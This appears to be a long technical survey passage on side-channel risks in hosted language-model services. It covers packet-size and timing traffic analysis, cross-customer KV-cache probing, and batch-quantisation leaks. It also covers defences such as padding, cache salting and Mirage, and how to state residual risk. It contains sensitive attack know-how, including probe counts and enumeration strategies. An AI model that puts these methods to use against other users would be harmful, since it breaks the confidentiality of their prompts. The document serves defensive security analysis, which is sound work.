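Traffic also reveals which model is answering. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models and recorded the 60,000 interactions. They also recorded teams of AI agents (programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks) working on ten kinds of job. The paper's abstract and detailed results give different figures.

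| What the observer infers | Abstract | Detailed results | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| Which of six prompt categories | 76.7% | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Which of ten agent tasks | up to 90.7% | 85–86% | 10% |

The detailed figures are safer to cite because the paper explains how it obtained them. The 67.4% figure for prompt categories is based only on the model's answers. The size of the encrypted request alone identified the category 52% of the time, because people who want a summary paste in long documents. Padding the answer does not hide the size of the request, so an observer of the lawyer's network can still estimate the contract's length from the upload.

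Hiding one kind of feature did little to prevent identification. When the experimenters withheld packet sizes from the classifier that identifies models, its accuracy did not drop, because the pattern of bursts carried the same information. After removing every measure of size and volume, they could still identify an agent team's task 54 to 59% of the time from the timing of its work.

All of these results come from closed-world tests, in which the right answer was always on the observer's list. The models were small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the experimenters' own server. A commercial service handles other customers' requests at the same time, which should make the timing noisier. Accuracy also fell to 52% when a classifier trained on agents organised in one way had to identify the tasks of agents organised in another.

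Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested 13 existing methods on traffic from agents that used real web services. In 72.7% of cases, the best method recognised which of five scenarios an agent was in. All 13 were more than 90% accurate at spotting malicious tasks, but only 20 of the 209 test cases were malicious, so a program that always answered "harmless" would also score 90%. Seven of the 13 missed more than half of the malicious cases.

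### Hiding sizes and timing

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both easy to attack and hard to protect.

| Defence | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text added to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | More bandwidth |
| Tokens sent in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps, with a short delay |
| Fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

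Padding was measured on Microsoft's live service, while grouping and fake packets were simulated on recorded traffic. Grouping worked much better for most other models. Fake packets were also more effective on other models, lowering the score of a size-based attack on one of xAI's models from 90% to 72%.

Although the padding lowers the score by less than five points, McDonald and Bar Or judge that it probably removes the practical risk from current attacks. Base rates explain how both can be true. In the main experiment, without padding, the same Microsoft model scored 93.4%, but its projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall with 10,000 ordinary conversations per target, which would be useless for mass surveillance. With nine ordinary conversations per target, the same error rate gives a precision of about 96%, so the reassurance does not extend to someone who is already a suspect.

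Stronger padding is available. Wei and colleagues found that random padding cut their attack's accuracy by 70% and multiplied the payload by up to 8.7, while padding every packet to one fixed size cut it by 98% and multiplied the payload by 230. Even the larger increase adds little data per answer, because the original payload is so small. At about 4.5 characters per token, a 400-token answer contains 1.8 kilobytes of text, and 230 times that is roughly 415 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Each token already travels with a hundred bytes or more of overhead, so total traffic would grow about elevenfold. This would noticeably raise costs for an operator with hundreds of millions of users, but an operator that serves law firms might accept the expense.

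Fixed-size records still reveal their timing and the total length of the answer. To hide the timing, the service can send a 1,000-byte record every 100 milliseconds from the moment it receives the request, using padding when it has no text ready. An answer that takes 8.5 seconds then becomes 85 records of the same size, and the observer learns only that number. Rounding up to the next multiple of 50 makes it 100. If no answer exceeds 400 records, the observer sees one of eight possible lengths, which is at most three bits of information. The user waits up to a tenth of a second longer for each piece of text, and in this example the stream continues for 1.5 seconds after the answer ends.

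Differential privacy offers a way to trade some of that cost for a measured leak. NetShaper, a system from 2024 that McDonald and Bar Or describe but did not test, sits between the service and the network and sends data at regular intervals, in amounts that include random noise. Its designer decides which pairs of streams should look alike. Differential privacy in its simplest form then guarantees that no observation is more than e^ε times as likely under one stream of a pair as under the other, which limits the adversary's advantage to

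Adv ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The limit on an eavesdropper's advantage is 0.05 with ε = 0.1 and 0.46 with ε = 1. The values of ε add up over repeated observations, so ten answers at 0.1 each could give the eavesdropper an advantage of 0.46 in inferring a subject the answers all share. The guarantee holds against any classifier, including future ones, whereas the AUPRC scores describe only the three in the experiment.

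### What providers have deployed

Cloudflare added random padding to its inference service in 2024, after hearing from Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers, which the paper does not name, declined or never replied.

OpenAI protects its streams by adding a field of random characters to each message. The field is on by default, according to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, part of the documentation for OpenAI's programming libraries. Developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they "trust the network links" between their application and OpenAI. A developer who turns it off changes the threat model for all of the application's users, who have no way to see the setting.

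Padding also protects only the connection it is applied to. Zhang and colleagues sorted the applications they studied into seven kinds of deployment and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors run themselves. A typical legal assistant, for example, is a website that another company builds on a vendor's API. The vendor may group or pad the tokens it sends to that company's server, but the server unpacks them and streams them to the browser one by one. In the tests, an observer of GPT-4o's API identified the topic of 73% of medical conversations, and an observer of a chatbot built on a GPT model identified 92%. Zhang and colleagues list Cloudflare as the only company that explicitly pads API traffic, which conflicts with OpenAI's documentation. A reviewer can find out whether a particular service pads its traffic by capturing a few answers and looking at the packets.

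Cloudflare also pads other providers' answers when they pass through its gateway. The gateway has to read the stream to do this, so the customer gains protection from eavesdroppers but adds Cloudflare to the trusted computing base. An attested service can avoid this by padding the answer inside the TEE before encryption, which also hides the sizes from the operator.

Microsoft advises worried users to turn off streaming, use a virtual private network (VPN), or avoid sensitive topics on networks they don't trust. A VPN hides the destination from the local network, but the VPN company then sees packets of nearly their original sizes.

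### Integrity while the answer is arriving

Streaming weakens integrity as well as confidentiality. TLS stops a network attacker from changing or reordering parts of an answer, but the attacker can still cut the connection. If the reply is a single message of declared length, the browser recognises that the cut left it incomplete. If a streamed list of seven weak clauses stops after the fourth, the lawyer sees a readable list with three clauses missing. Most streaming formats end with a message that gives the reason the model stopped, and the interface has to treat an answer without one as unfinished. An attacker who can track the answer's length from its packets can also choose when to cut it off.

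A hostile gateway has the same opportunity in an end-to-end encrypted service. Encrypting each piece of the stream separately is not enough, because the gateway could drop some pieces. Each piece needs an authenticated position in the sequence, and the last one needs an authenticated end marker.

A safety filter that checks the complete answer finishes after the user has read most of it. The operator can instead hold back a window of *w* tokens to check, which delays the first visible text by *w* times the gap between tokens. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 50-token window adds one second. A shorter window releases more of an answer before its harm becomes clear. Deleting text from the screen afterwards works only if the customer's software carries out the deletion, and an agent may already have acted on the text. Someone watching the encrypted traffic can also detect blocking, because a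 stream that stops early and ends in a stock refusal has a recognisable pattern. Weiss and colleagues point out that refusals follow set phrases and often repeat the subject of the request.

### Whether metadata belongs in the threat model

Some designers leave traffic analysis out of scope because padding costs money and the attacks work best under laboratory conditions. Cloudflare reproduced the results of Weiss and colleagues on the supplied examples but found that accuracy varied greatly on other prompts and models. It also observed that the attacker cannot check a guess against the real text, so a fluent reconstruction may be entirely wrong. Cloudflare still considered the risk worth fixing.

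McDonald and Bar Or want threat models to cover metadata because the people most at risk live where asking about certain subjects is dangerous. An eavesdropper can harm them by learning the topic of a conversation without reading any of its words. A wrong guess may also harm the person flagged.

People who monitor networks disagree about whether traffic analysis intrudes on private content. Li and colleagues present it as a way for companies to audit AI agents without inspecting that content. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which proposes a tool for finding unauthorised agents on company computers, argues that inferring topics from traffic comes uncomfortably close to reading what a governance tool should leave alone. If traffic reveals the topic, monitoring it is a form of inspecting content, and a service that promises confidential prompts has to account for it.

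Metadata accumulates in gateway logs as well as on the network. Many services route easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, and their gateways record the choice. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, surveyed eleven such systems and found that at least six can log the model and the caller for each request even when content logging is off. In real chat logs, one router sent requests about harassment and self-harm to the stronger model 19 percentage points less often than other requests of the same length. Twenty routing decisions gave some indication of who often asked medical questions, but the result fell short of the threshold Chen had set in advance. Padding the network traffic does not change these records. A threat model that excludes traffic analysis because eavesdroppers are rare still has to specify who can read the gateway's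 logs.

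## What one customer can learn about another

An adversary who is another customer of the service needs only an account and a clock, while an eavesdropper needs a place on the network path and a reader of gateway logs needs access to the operator's systems. The adversary sends ordinary paid requests and times the answers. It never sees the lawyer's traffic, but when the two share machines, the lawyer's requests can change how quickly the adversary's answers arrive.

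### How a fast answer gives a prompt away

Most leakage between customers comes from the prefix cache, which lets the engine skip prefill for any prompt opening it has recently processed. An attacker can therefore guess how another customer's contract begins, send that text as a prompt, and check whether the first token comes back unusually fast.

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the timing difference on an NVIDIA A100 GPU running a 7-billion-parameter model. With 2,119 tokens to reuse, time to first token fell from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. With 1,447 tokens it fell from 104.1 to 38.7, since a shorter match saves less work. These timings come from the server's own counters, and network delays would blur the gap for a remote customer. A different engine on a laptop showed a larger gap, 1,861 against 173 milliseconds, which suggests that the leak comes from prefix caching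 in general and not from something specific to vLLM.

vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a hash that also covers the block before it:

*h*₀ = H(first 16 tokens)

*h*_j = H(*h*_(j−1), next 16 tokens).

A match has to start at the first token, so an application that puts the customer's name before its standard instructions would leak almost nothing between customers, but it would also reuse almost nothing.

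To probe a victim, an attacker has to share a cache with them. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that an audit found caches shared between users on 7 of 17 commercial APIs, and that providers then limited sharing to a single account. That boundary can still be too wide. If the lawyer's assistant is a product that another company built on a vendor's API, the vendor may treat all the law firms using it as one account, and a rival firm among them can probe the shared cache.

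### Four goals and four kinds of cache

How much a prober can learn depends on the cache and on what the prober wants. Addagada distinguishes four goals. *Reconstruction* recovers unknown text, *identification* picks the right text from a set of candidates, *confirmation* tests one specific text, and *enumeration* repeats that test for each text in a list. The table gives the approximate number of probes for each goal, where *V* is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary.

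| Cache | What one probe reveals | Reconstruct | Identify among *n* | Confirm | Enumerate a list of *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block prefix cache (vLLM) | How many whole blocks match | Up to *V*¹⁶ per block | Up to *n* | 1 | *m* |
| Radix-tree prefix cache (SGLang) | How many tokens match | Up to *V* per token | Up to *n* | 1 | *m* |
| Exact-response cache | Whether this whole prompt is stored | Up to *V*^*L* for *L* tokens | Up to *n* | 1 | *m* |
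| Semantic cache, which reuses answers to similar questions | Whether a similar prompt is stored | Approximate meaning only | Up to *n*, if the candidates differ enough | 1, but a similar prompt also counts | *m*, with the same caveat |

Addagada's example uses a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. Guessing a free block of 16 tokens could take 152,000¹⁶, or about 10⁸³, tries, which is impossible. But many business prompts follow a template, such as "Show transactions for account <number> in <month>", and anyone who has used the application knows the template. An unknown eight-digit account number leaves 10⁸ possibilities, or as few as 10⁴ if the prober knows which branch issued it. Checking whether somebody recently asked about account 12345678 takes a single request. (If the month falls in the same block and the prober doesn't know it, the check takes up to 12.)

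The middle figure is less alarming because cached text expires. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers say they keep cached text for between five minutes and 24 hours. Trying 10⁸ numbers within 24 hours would take about 1,160 requests a second. Trying 10⁴ within five minutes would take about 33 a second, which a determined customer could manage.

Longer cache blocks make it harder to reconstruct another customer's prompt but do nothing to stop an attacker from confirming a guess, so the same cache settings can be secure against one goal and not the other. A rival who has the lawyer's standard contract and a list of 50 companies can send 50 openings, each naming a different company, and may learn which one the client is dealing with.

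We can therefore interpret a success rate only if we know the attacker's goal and prior knowledge. Addagada puts three well-known attacks in different parts of the grid: EarlyBird reconstructs text token by token, PromptPeek identifies a prompt from known candidates, and InputSnatch fills in the unknown fields of a known template. So their reported rates of 100%, 99–100% and 62% (for disease names) measure different things. This classification is open to dispute, because Sun and Xiao describe PromptPeek as reconstructing prompts token by token, which would make its 99% much more worrying.

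### A separate cache for each customer

The simplest defence adds a secret value, called a salt, to the first hash:

*h*₀ = H(salt ‖ first 16 tokens).

Each customer has a different salt, and because every later hash depends on the first, no block of the lawyer's contract has the same label as a block of anyone else's prompt. The prober's guesses never match the lawyer's cached blocks, even when the guessed text is correct. This removes the signal for all four goals and adds about a microsecond per request. It doesn't work for semantic caches, which match prompts by meaning, not by label, so the operator has to give each customer a separate index.

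Addagada's system, KVGov, combines salting with other controls, and Addagada reports that attacks succeed 100% of the time without it and 0% with it. Both figures come from a simulation in which a cache hit always takes 5 milliseconds and a miss 50, and Addagada acknowledges that they follow from how the simulation works, so the case for salting rests on the hashing argument. The results for partial defences are more informative. Clearing the cache after each session still left simulated success rates of 19.5% for PromptPeek and 9.8% for InputSnatch. Adding random delays appeared to stop PromptPeek but not InputSnatch. The failure against InputSnatch is an artefact, because the simulated attack checks the cache directly, while a real customer can only infer its contents from timing or the bill.

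Salting reduces cache reuse, and the loss depends on how much customers' prompts have in common. In tests by Yan and Zhang, a server with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches. Sun and Xiao found smaller losses in *Isonomy*, where isolating accounts kept 94.5% of the throughput on one workload and 80% on another in which accounts shared more text. Law firms that each upload their own contracts share little beyond the application's instructions, so they would probably lose less throughput.

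To recover most of the loss, Addagada proposes applying the salt only where the private text begins. With 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, this would keep about 93% of the benefit of sharing, a figure extrapolated from the timings above. vLLM doesn't yet offer the setting this proposal needs. A prober could still learn that somebody had recently used the shared part. This is harmless if every customer uses the same instructions, but not if the shared part is a template for hostile takeovers.

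### Mirage

Yan and Zhang's Mirage keeps one cache for all customers and hides cache hits only from those who seem to be probing. It relies on the fact that someone reconstructing unknown text has to try many different continuations of the same beginning, which ordinary users rarely do.

Mirage keeps a score for each prompt beginning that the operator treats as sensitive. Every new continuation adds 1, exact repeats add nothing, and the score shrinks by 0.5% a second. The first new continuation brings the score to 1, which is within the limit, so the answer goes out at full speed. A second one soon afterwards takes it to nearly 2, and Mirage starts delaying answers to prompts with that beginning. Without new continuations, a score of 2 takes 138 seconds to fall to 1. Mirage stores the scores outside the GPU, so an attacker can't reset them by flooding the cache.

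To choose the delay, Mirage uses recent genuine misses to estimate a target time τ for the first token, near the slow end of what a miss would take. If the first token is actually ready at time *t*, Mirage calculates

Δ = max(0, τ − *t*)

and sends every token Δ later than it otherwise would. For example, if the first token is ready after 150 milliseconds and the target is 418, the whole stream moves back by 268 milliseconds. Holding back only the first token would not work, because the engine would keep producing others and release them in a burst. The GPU never waits, so it can spend the time it saved on other requests. Mirage also shuffles the order of answers to simultaneous probes, because SGLang can serve the prompt with the longest match first.

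Yan and Zhang also prove a lower bound on the number of probes that a reconstruction needs. Let *H* be the attacker's uncertainty about the secret in bits, and let *C* be the most that one probe can reveal. An attacker who must almost always be right needs at least *H*/*C* probes. Under Mirage, *N*₁ probes go through without delay, and each later one reveals at most δ_eq bits, so the bound becomes

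*k* ≥ *N*₁ + (*H* − *N*₁)/δ_eq,

counting each undelayed probe as one bit. The residual gap δ_eq is the largest advantage that any test could have in telling a delayed hit from a genuine miss. To estimate it, Yan and Zhang trained a classifier on repeated timings and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random hit above a random miss. The AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, which gives δ_eq ≈ 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06. Without a defence it was 0.96.

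An eight-digit number carries about 26.6 bits, so an attacker needs at least 27 probes without a defence and at least 1 + 25.6/0.06 ≈ 428 with Mirage. On a block cache, the attacker would need many millions of guesses, because they would learn almost nothing from each wrong guess.

The value 0.06 is itself only an estimate, and Yan and Zhang acknowledge that a better classifier could find a larger gap. Their own tests suggest as much. On a 14-billion-parameter model, a classifier that looked only at the gaps between tokens reached an AUC of 0.63. The same calculation then gives δ_eq ≈ 0.26, which lowers the bound to about 100 probes. (How such gaps accumulate over many requests matters for any statement of residual risk.)

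On the same model, Mirage sharply reduced the success rates of three complete attacks: EarlyBird's fell from 92.4% to 0.2%, InputSnatch's from 59.4% to 0.4%, and OptiLeak's, which uses the order of answers, from 68.8% to zero. Separate caches did about as well. But in a test on a smaller model, the first visitor to a sensitive document waited 150 milliseconds with Mirage, compared with 417 when Mirage delayed every answer.

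Yan and Zhang leave hardware and token counts out of their threat model and don't claim to hide what the undelayed probes reveal. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on single GPUs. Because they consider only timing, an API that reports how many tokens came from the cache, or discounts them on the bill, would still reveal cache hits. Isonomy adjusts the token counts and the bill as well.

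The undelayed probe is the main weakness, because an attacker needs only one probe to confirm a guess. Yan and Zhang show that this probe recovers the secret no more often than the attacker could have guessed it. That makes an unknown paragraph hard to recover, but it gives little protection when the attacker has a shortlist. A rival who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the lawyer's client is a certain company can find out with one request. Mirage also scores each authenticated customer separately, so 50 paid accounts would allow 50 such requests. A single score for everyone would prevent this, but Mirage delayed 93% of requests when Yan and Zhang tried that with many legitimate users of one document. The operator can instead set the number of undelayed probes to zero, which slows first visits.

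A patient attacker might also wait for the score to fall between guesses. The attack succeeded 76.5% of the time in a test that reset the score before each guess, kept the victim's entry cached throughout and ignored the attacker's own additions to the cache. Yan and Zhang reply that on a busy server the victim's entry would be gone from the cache before the attacker finished. This is plausible if the cache keeps text for five minutes, but much less so if the provider keeps it for a day.

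### The time a hit saves

Delaying the answer to a probe doesn't remove the time that a cache hit saves. An engine such as vLLM processes a limited number of tokens in each step and starts the next step at once if work is waiting. If a probe hits, the engine skips some work, and the requests queued behind the probe finish earlier. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao measured this on an idle server. A hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests queued behind the probe finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. The prober can send those 16 requests and time them instead of the probe.

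Sun and Xiao used this method against an idealised defence that made the probe's own answer look exactly like a miss. The attacker still detected hits with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99, using one probe per secret. Adding random delays to every answer would work only if the delays were very long. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, the average delay had to be 9 to 16 times the time a hit saved, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer.

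Mirage was not among the defences that Sun and Xiao compared, but it is probably vulnerable, because it deliberately gives the saved GPU time to other requests. The prober's extra requests can contain random text with no sensitive beginning, so Mirage would not delay them unless the operator treated every request as sensitive.

They also prove that this is a general problem. Any benefit that customers can observe from other people's cached text is also a signal. If ε is the largest advantage that a defence allows a prober, and *k* other accounts hold a text, then sharing that text can improve a customer's average response time by at most

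*R* × *k* × ε,

where *R* is the range of possible response times. With *R* = 1 second, *k* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the gain is at most a tenth of a second. With ε = 0, customers gain nothing, and only the operator benefits from the saved work. Sun and Xiao conclude that operators who need isolation should use salts, and that whoever knows the real boundary should set them. For the lawyer, that means the company that built the legal assistant should supply a different salt for each firm.

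The indirect attack requires that customers can notice each other's load, which may not be true of the largest services. For *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao tested APIs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by sending a prompt of at least 98,000 tokens and timing short requests sent just after it. A single short request could detect the long prompt with an advantage of at most 0.037, which by their argument limits the advantage in detecting a hit to twice that, or 0.074. The limits for groups of short requests were looser, at up to 0.148, or nearly 0.3 when doubled. Sun and Xiao found no sign of a leak, but their tests can't rule out a modest one. A legal service that runs its own model on one or two GPUs can't rely on these results and would have to run the test itself.

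### How load changes the signal

Most attack papers measure timing on a quiet machine. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) used a live vLLM server with real users and added background requests. The signal is the difference between the average times of cache hits and misses, divided by their typical variation. Two background clients reduced it from 0.78 to 0.21, and adding more made little further difference. In a later experiment, the chance of ranking a hit ahead of a miss fell from 0.650 to 0.531 when background requests overlapped about 61% of the probing time, then rose to 0.574 when they overlapped nearly all of it. Irregular load may disturb timings more than steady load, although Abu Bakar establishes only a correlation. The drop also appeared on a two-GPU vLLM system, while results for SGLang were inconclusive.

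Abu Bakar calculates that a majority vote over nine probes would raise the success rate from 70% to 90% when there is no added load, but only from 53% to 56% at the worst point. These figures assume that the probes are independent, but the first probe puts its own text in the cache, so every later one is a hit regardless of what the lawyer sent. Repeating the probe helps only if that entry leaves the cache and the lawyer sends the text again.

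Abu Bakar doesn't regard load as a defence, since a prober can wait for a quiet hour. A stronger reason is that the indirect attack, which times the requests behind the probe, still works under load. Sun and Xiao replayed real traffic at up to half of a server's capacity and tested how well each attack detected a 1,024-token secret. Timing the probe itself gave an advantage of at most 0.19, while timing the requests behind it gave at least 0.98. At three-quarters of capacity, the indirect attack's advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the victim's text had already left the cache.

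As with an eavesdropper's classifier, false alarms matter more when few of the guesses are right. Sun and Xiao put the false-alarm rate below 0.61%. A positive answer is therefore right at least 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 is in the cache, but that minimum falls to 14% if only one in 1,000 is.

### Leaks through a shared batch

Customers can also affect the numbers in each other's answers. To save memory and time, many services *quantise* a model's intermediate values, which means rounding them to one of 256 levels. In *dynamic* quantisation, the engine chooses the size of the rounding step while it runs. Some settings choose one step for the whole batch, based on the largest and smallest values in it:

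step = (max − min)/255.

Suppose the prober's values lie between −1 and 1. When they are quantized alone, the step is about 0.008, and 0.3 rounds to 0.298. If the lawyer's request is in the same batch and contains a value of 4, the step grows to about 0.020, and 0.3 rounds to 0.294. This changes the probabilities the model assigns to the prober's next token, which some APIs report.

*Leak Your Data Across the Batch* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that a prober can use this change to recover the other customer's text. The prober runs the same model on its own computer, tries possible tokens for the other request, and keeps the one that reproduces the probability it received. The attack recovered 99.6 to 100% of the tokens and took about 1,000 to 1,300 guesses per token on general-purpose models. With an open-weight model, the operator would see none of the guesses. The attack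 works while the model is writing, so it would expose the answer the lawyer receives but not the contract itself.

The experimental conditions favoured the attacker. The models had between 1 million and 135 million parameters, each batch contained only two requests, and the results exclude runs that took more than four hours. The method also needs probabilities to match to within about one part in a million. But when Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial service 20 times with randomness turned off, the probabilities varied noticeably between answers. The experiment shows that the leak exists, but not that the attack would work against a large service today.

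Separate caches and delayed answers don't stop this leak, because it comes through the values rather than the timing. Choosing the rounding step separately for each token does. Most engines already do this for 8-bit integers, and it can be faster on a GPU. The risky settings include vLLM's built-in option to quantise to 8-bit floating-point numbers at run time, the equivalent per-batch option in SGLang, and the default dynamic modes of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. A reviewer can find out whether an engine has this leak by asking for its quantisation setting, which few threat models mention.

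## Stating residual risk for reviewers

Salted caches, padded streams and per-token rounding all leave an attacker something to exploit, and readers can judge a service only if its designers say what. Rescorla and Korver write that every internet standard should include "a clear description of the residual risk to the user or operator" once the defences are in place. Their "should" is lower-case, in a document that capitalises its binding requirements, so this is strong advice. Under a neighbouring rule that is binding, authors MUST describe which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)", which in-scope attacks would succeed, and which the protocol prevents.

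Rescorla and Korver trace residual risk to four sources. A related protocol may fail, programmers may implement the design incorrectly, the security technology may break (for example, a cipher with a 40-bit key), or the specification may not cover a risk. In a formal model, the weak cipher and the faulty program count as failed assumptions. Risks that remain even when every defence works need a separate list that gives the status of each.

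| Status | What the authors claim | Example from the lawyer's service |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | Nothing about this attacker | Someone fits a device between a memory module and its slot |
| Accepted | The attack works, and the operator has decided to live with it | An observer on the network learns roughly how long the contract is |
| Reduced but not removed | The attack still works, but less well, by a stated amount | Another customer can tell a cache hit from a miss slightly more often than chance |

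The binding rule covers only attacks that succeed and attacks that the protocol prevents, so it has no category for a reduced risk. Random padding on Microsoft's streams lowered a classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. An author could honestly put that result under either label, and can avoid the choice by giving both scores.

Calling an accepted risk "out of scope" is a worse mistake. An adversary who can read every packet can also measure it, so a paper that assumes such an adversary but excludes "traffic analysis" has accepted the leak without stating it. The residual-risk statement should also name who bears an accepted risk, which may not be the party that accepted it. For example, a developer who turns off OpenAI's padding saves bandwidth but exposes their users.

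### Excluded capabilities, with reasons

"Physical attacks and side channels are out of scope" gives a reviewer nothing to check. A better version for the lawyer's service might read:

> "We exclude attackers who can attach hardware to a server's memory. The chip makers do not defend against them, and only 12 employees can enter the server hall. Any of those employees could read prompts."

An auditor can confirm both reasons, and the last sentence tells the lawyer what the exclusion costs.

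Few papers seem to state what their attacker models exclude. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 programs that scan code for security flaws, found 28 papers that described an attacker model. Six of them assumed that nobody could bypass the system's security mechanisms. Two excluded compromised components, and one excluded physical access.

Excluding the internal network from an inference service's threat model is tempting but needs a specific justification. Rescorla and Korver insist that authors consider deployment across the global internet without firewalls, even if only to justify leaving it out. They give three reasons for not relying on a closed network: protocols built for one often end up on the internet, networks that look disconnected may not be, and insiders already have access. "We exclude attacks on KV transfers because the cluster network is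 private" addresses none of these problems. An acceptable justification would identify the control that isolates the network and who tests it.

Authors who treat the operator as an attacker also have to say so, because the default threat model still leaves the operator out. Arkko and Farrell proposed additions to it, but these never got beyond a draft, which they last revised in February 2021 and which has expired.

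A reviewer should also check whether the exclusions conflict with the capabilities granted elsewhere, as they do in OpenPcc's treatment of the hardware's keys.

### A theorem with its exceptions written in

A theorem can carry the same information in its conclusion:

*A* ⇒ *B* ∨ *P*₁ ∨ … ∨ *P*ₙ.

In words, if *A* happened, then either *B* or one of the exceptions *P*₁ to *P*ₙ also happened. Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*, proved theorems of this kind about phone apps that warned people of contact with someone who had COVID-19. Here *A* is a warning on an honest phone. *B* is that the phone had been near the phone of someone who, according to a health authority's diagnosis, was contagious at that time. Morio and colleagues found the exceptions as follows.

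1. They asked Tamarin, the automated prover, to prove *A* ⇒ *B*. It returned an attack.
2. They described the class of similar attacks as a pattern, *P*₁.
3. They asked Tamarin to prove the weaker claim *A* ⇒ *B* ∨ *P*₁.
4. They added a pattern for each new attack until Tamarin found a proof.

This produced 27 patterns across three systems. Any attack that is possible in their models matches one of them.

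Morio and colleagues argue that an operator can check such a list more easily than an attacker model. A conventional model might let the attacker "compromise phones", whereas a pattern can specify the compromise of one phone that was near the victim's during the critical period. The operator then only has to decide whether that event is possible. To check a conventional model, the operator has to confirm that real attackers can do nothing beyond the listed capabilities. The risk of a specific event is also much easier to estimate than the risk of "an attack outside the threat model".

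They add that authors who fix the attacker in advance tend to call an attacker realistic only if they can defeat it. ROBERT, the system behind the French app, relies on a central server that could send a false warning to anyone. No technical change would prevent this, so a conventional analysis would exclude a compromised server from the start. The criticism also applies to inference papers that trust the operator because they have no defence against it.

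For the lawyer's service, "We prove the protocol secure against a Dolev–Yao adversary" hides the conditions that matter. With its exceptions written in, the claim might be:

> "If the lawyer's software accepts a connection, then the approved program on a listed machine holds the connection's keys, or someone has copied that machine's workload key, or someone has extracted the attestation key of a listed chip."

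The operator can now investigate whether workload keys ever leave the TEE and who has handled the listed chips.

The list of exceptions is complete only within the model. ROBERT shortens an authentication code to 40 bits, so a random forgery succeeds about once in a trillion attempts, but forgery is impossible in the Tamarin model, as Morio and colleagues acknowledge. A vague exception can also make the theorem useless, since "or the attacker compromised a component" is true of almost every breach.

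Most authors state their assumptions and prove that these are enough, which doesn't show that all of them are necessary. *Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) computes the smallest sets of assumptions that suffice. In its example, Bob sends Alice a random number, and she signs it along with both their names and sends it back, so that he knows he has just been talking to her.

| Attack | What would stop it |
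|---|---|
| Someone with Alice's key forges her signature | Alice's key stays secret |
| Bob reuses a number, and someone replays Alice's old answer | Bob never reuses a number |
| Someone with both keys forges signatures in both directions | Either key stays secret |

The assumptions have to stop the attack in every row, and the smallest set that does so is that Alice's key is secret and the numbers are fresh. If a paper also assumed that Bob's key is secret, readers would have to trust something the goal doesn't need.

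In a variant, Alice encrypts her answer under two shared keys, one layer inside the other. A forger then needs both keys, so the correct assumption is that the first key or the second stays secret. The assumption for the hybrid key exchange should also use "or", because the connection is safe if X25519 or ML-KEM-768 remains secure.

Mittal and Thakkar's program worked out which assumptions were needed for 18 goals in ten protocols. In a repaired version of the Kerberos login protocol, it found that the client can authenticate the server without one of the stated assumptions. Their model simplifies the repair, so this finding would have to be confirmed on the real protocol.

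### A bound on advantage

"Each request gives the adversary an advantage of at most 0.02, which is negligible" is a misleading sentence, because nothing limits the adversary to one request. Suppose that *q* requests all bear on the same secret, such as whether the contract names a certain company. Start with the case where it does, and switch the requests one at a time to the case where it doesn't. If each switch changes what the adversary sees by at most δ, then all *q* switches change it by at most *q*δ:

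Adv ≤ min(1, *q*δ).

With δ = 0.02, the limit reaches 1 after 50 requests. Every adversary satisfies a limit of 1, so the guarantee has become empty.

The real advantage may be smaller, depending on how the leaks in different requests are related. Each row of this table has an advantage of 0.02 for a single request.

| How the leak arises | Advantage after 50 requests |
|---|---|
| Every request gives a faint, independent hint that is right 51% of the time | 0.11 |
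| Each request has an independent 2% chance of revealing the secret outright | 0.64 |
| Exactly one request in the 50, at a random position, reveals the secret | 1 |

If the requests are independent, the limit tightens to 1 − (1 − δ)^*q* (the middle row). This is close to *q*δ while both are small (0.18 against 0.20 after ten requests), so authors usually quote the simpler formula. Even the faint hints add up to an advantage of about 0.95 after 10,000 requests. If a paper reports only δ, readers can't tell which row applies. For the gap of 0.06 that Yan and Zhang estimated for Mirage, *q*δ exceeds 1 at 17 requests and no longer limits the attacker's advantage.

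Cryptographic gaps start so small that they stay tiny even over many requests. If each request adds 2^−128, a trillion requests add up to only about 2^−88. Addagada relies on this kind of guarantee to keep caches separate, since a prober's label could match a victim's only through a collision. An attacker can wear down a defence that hides timing behind noise by sending more requests, but not this one.

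To promise a total advantage of 0.05 over 1,000 requests, the simple limit requires a δ of 0.00005. Nobody could confirm that by experiment, since a gap that small would take roughly 1.6 billion trials to detect. The figure has to follow from the design, for example from sending records of fixed size at fixed intervals. A defensible sentence would be:

> "A cached prompt survives for at most 24 hours. In that time, an adversary with one account and 1,000 requests gains a total advantage of at most 0.05."

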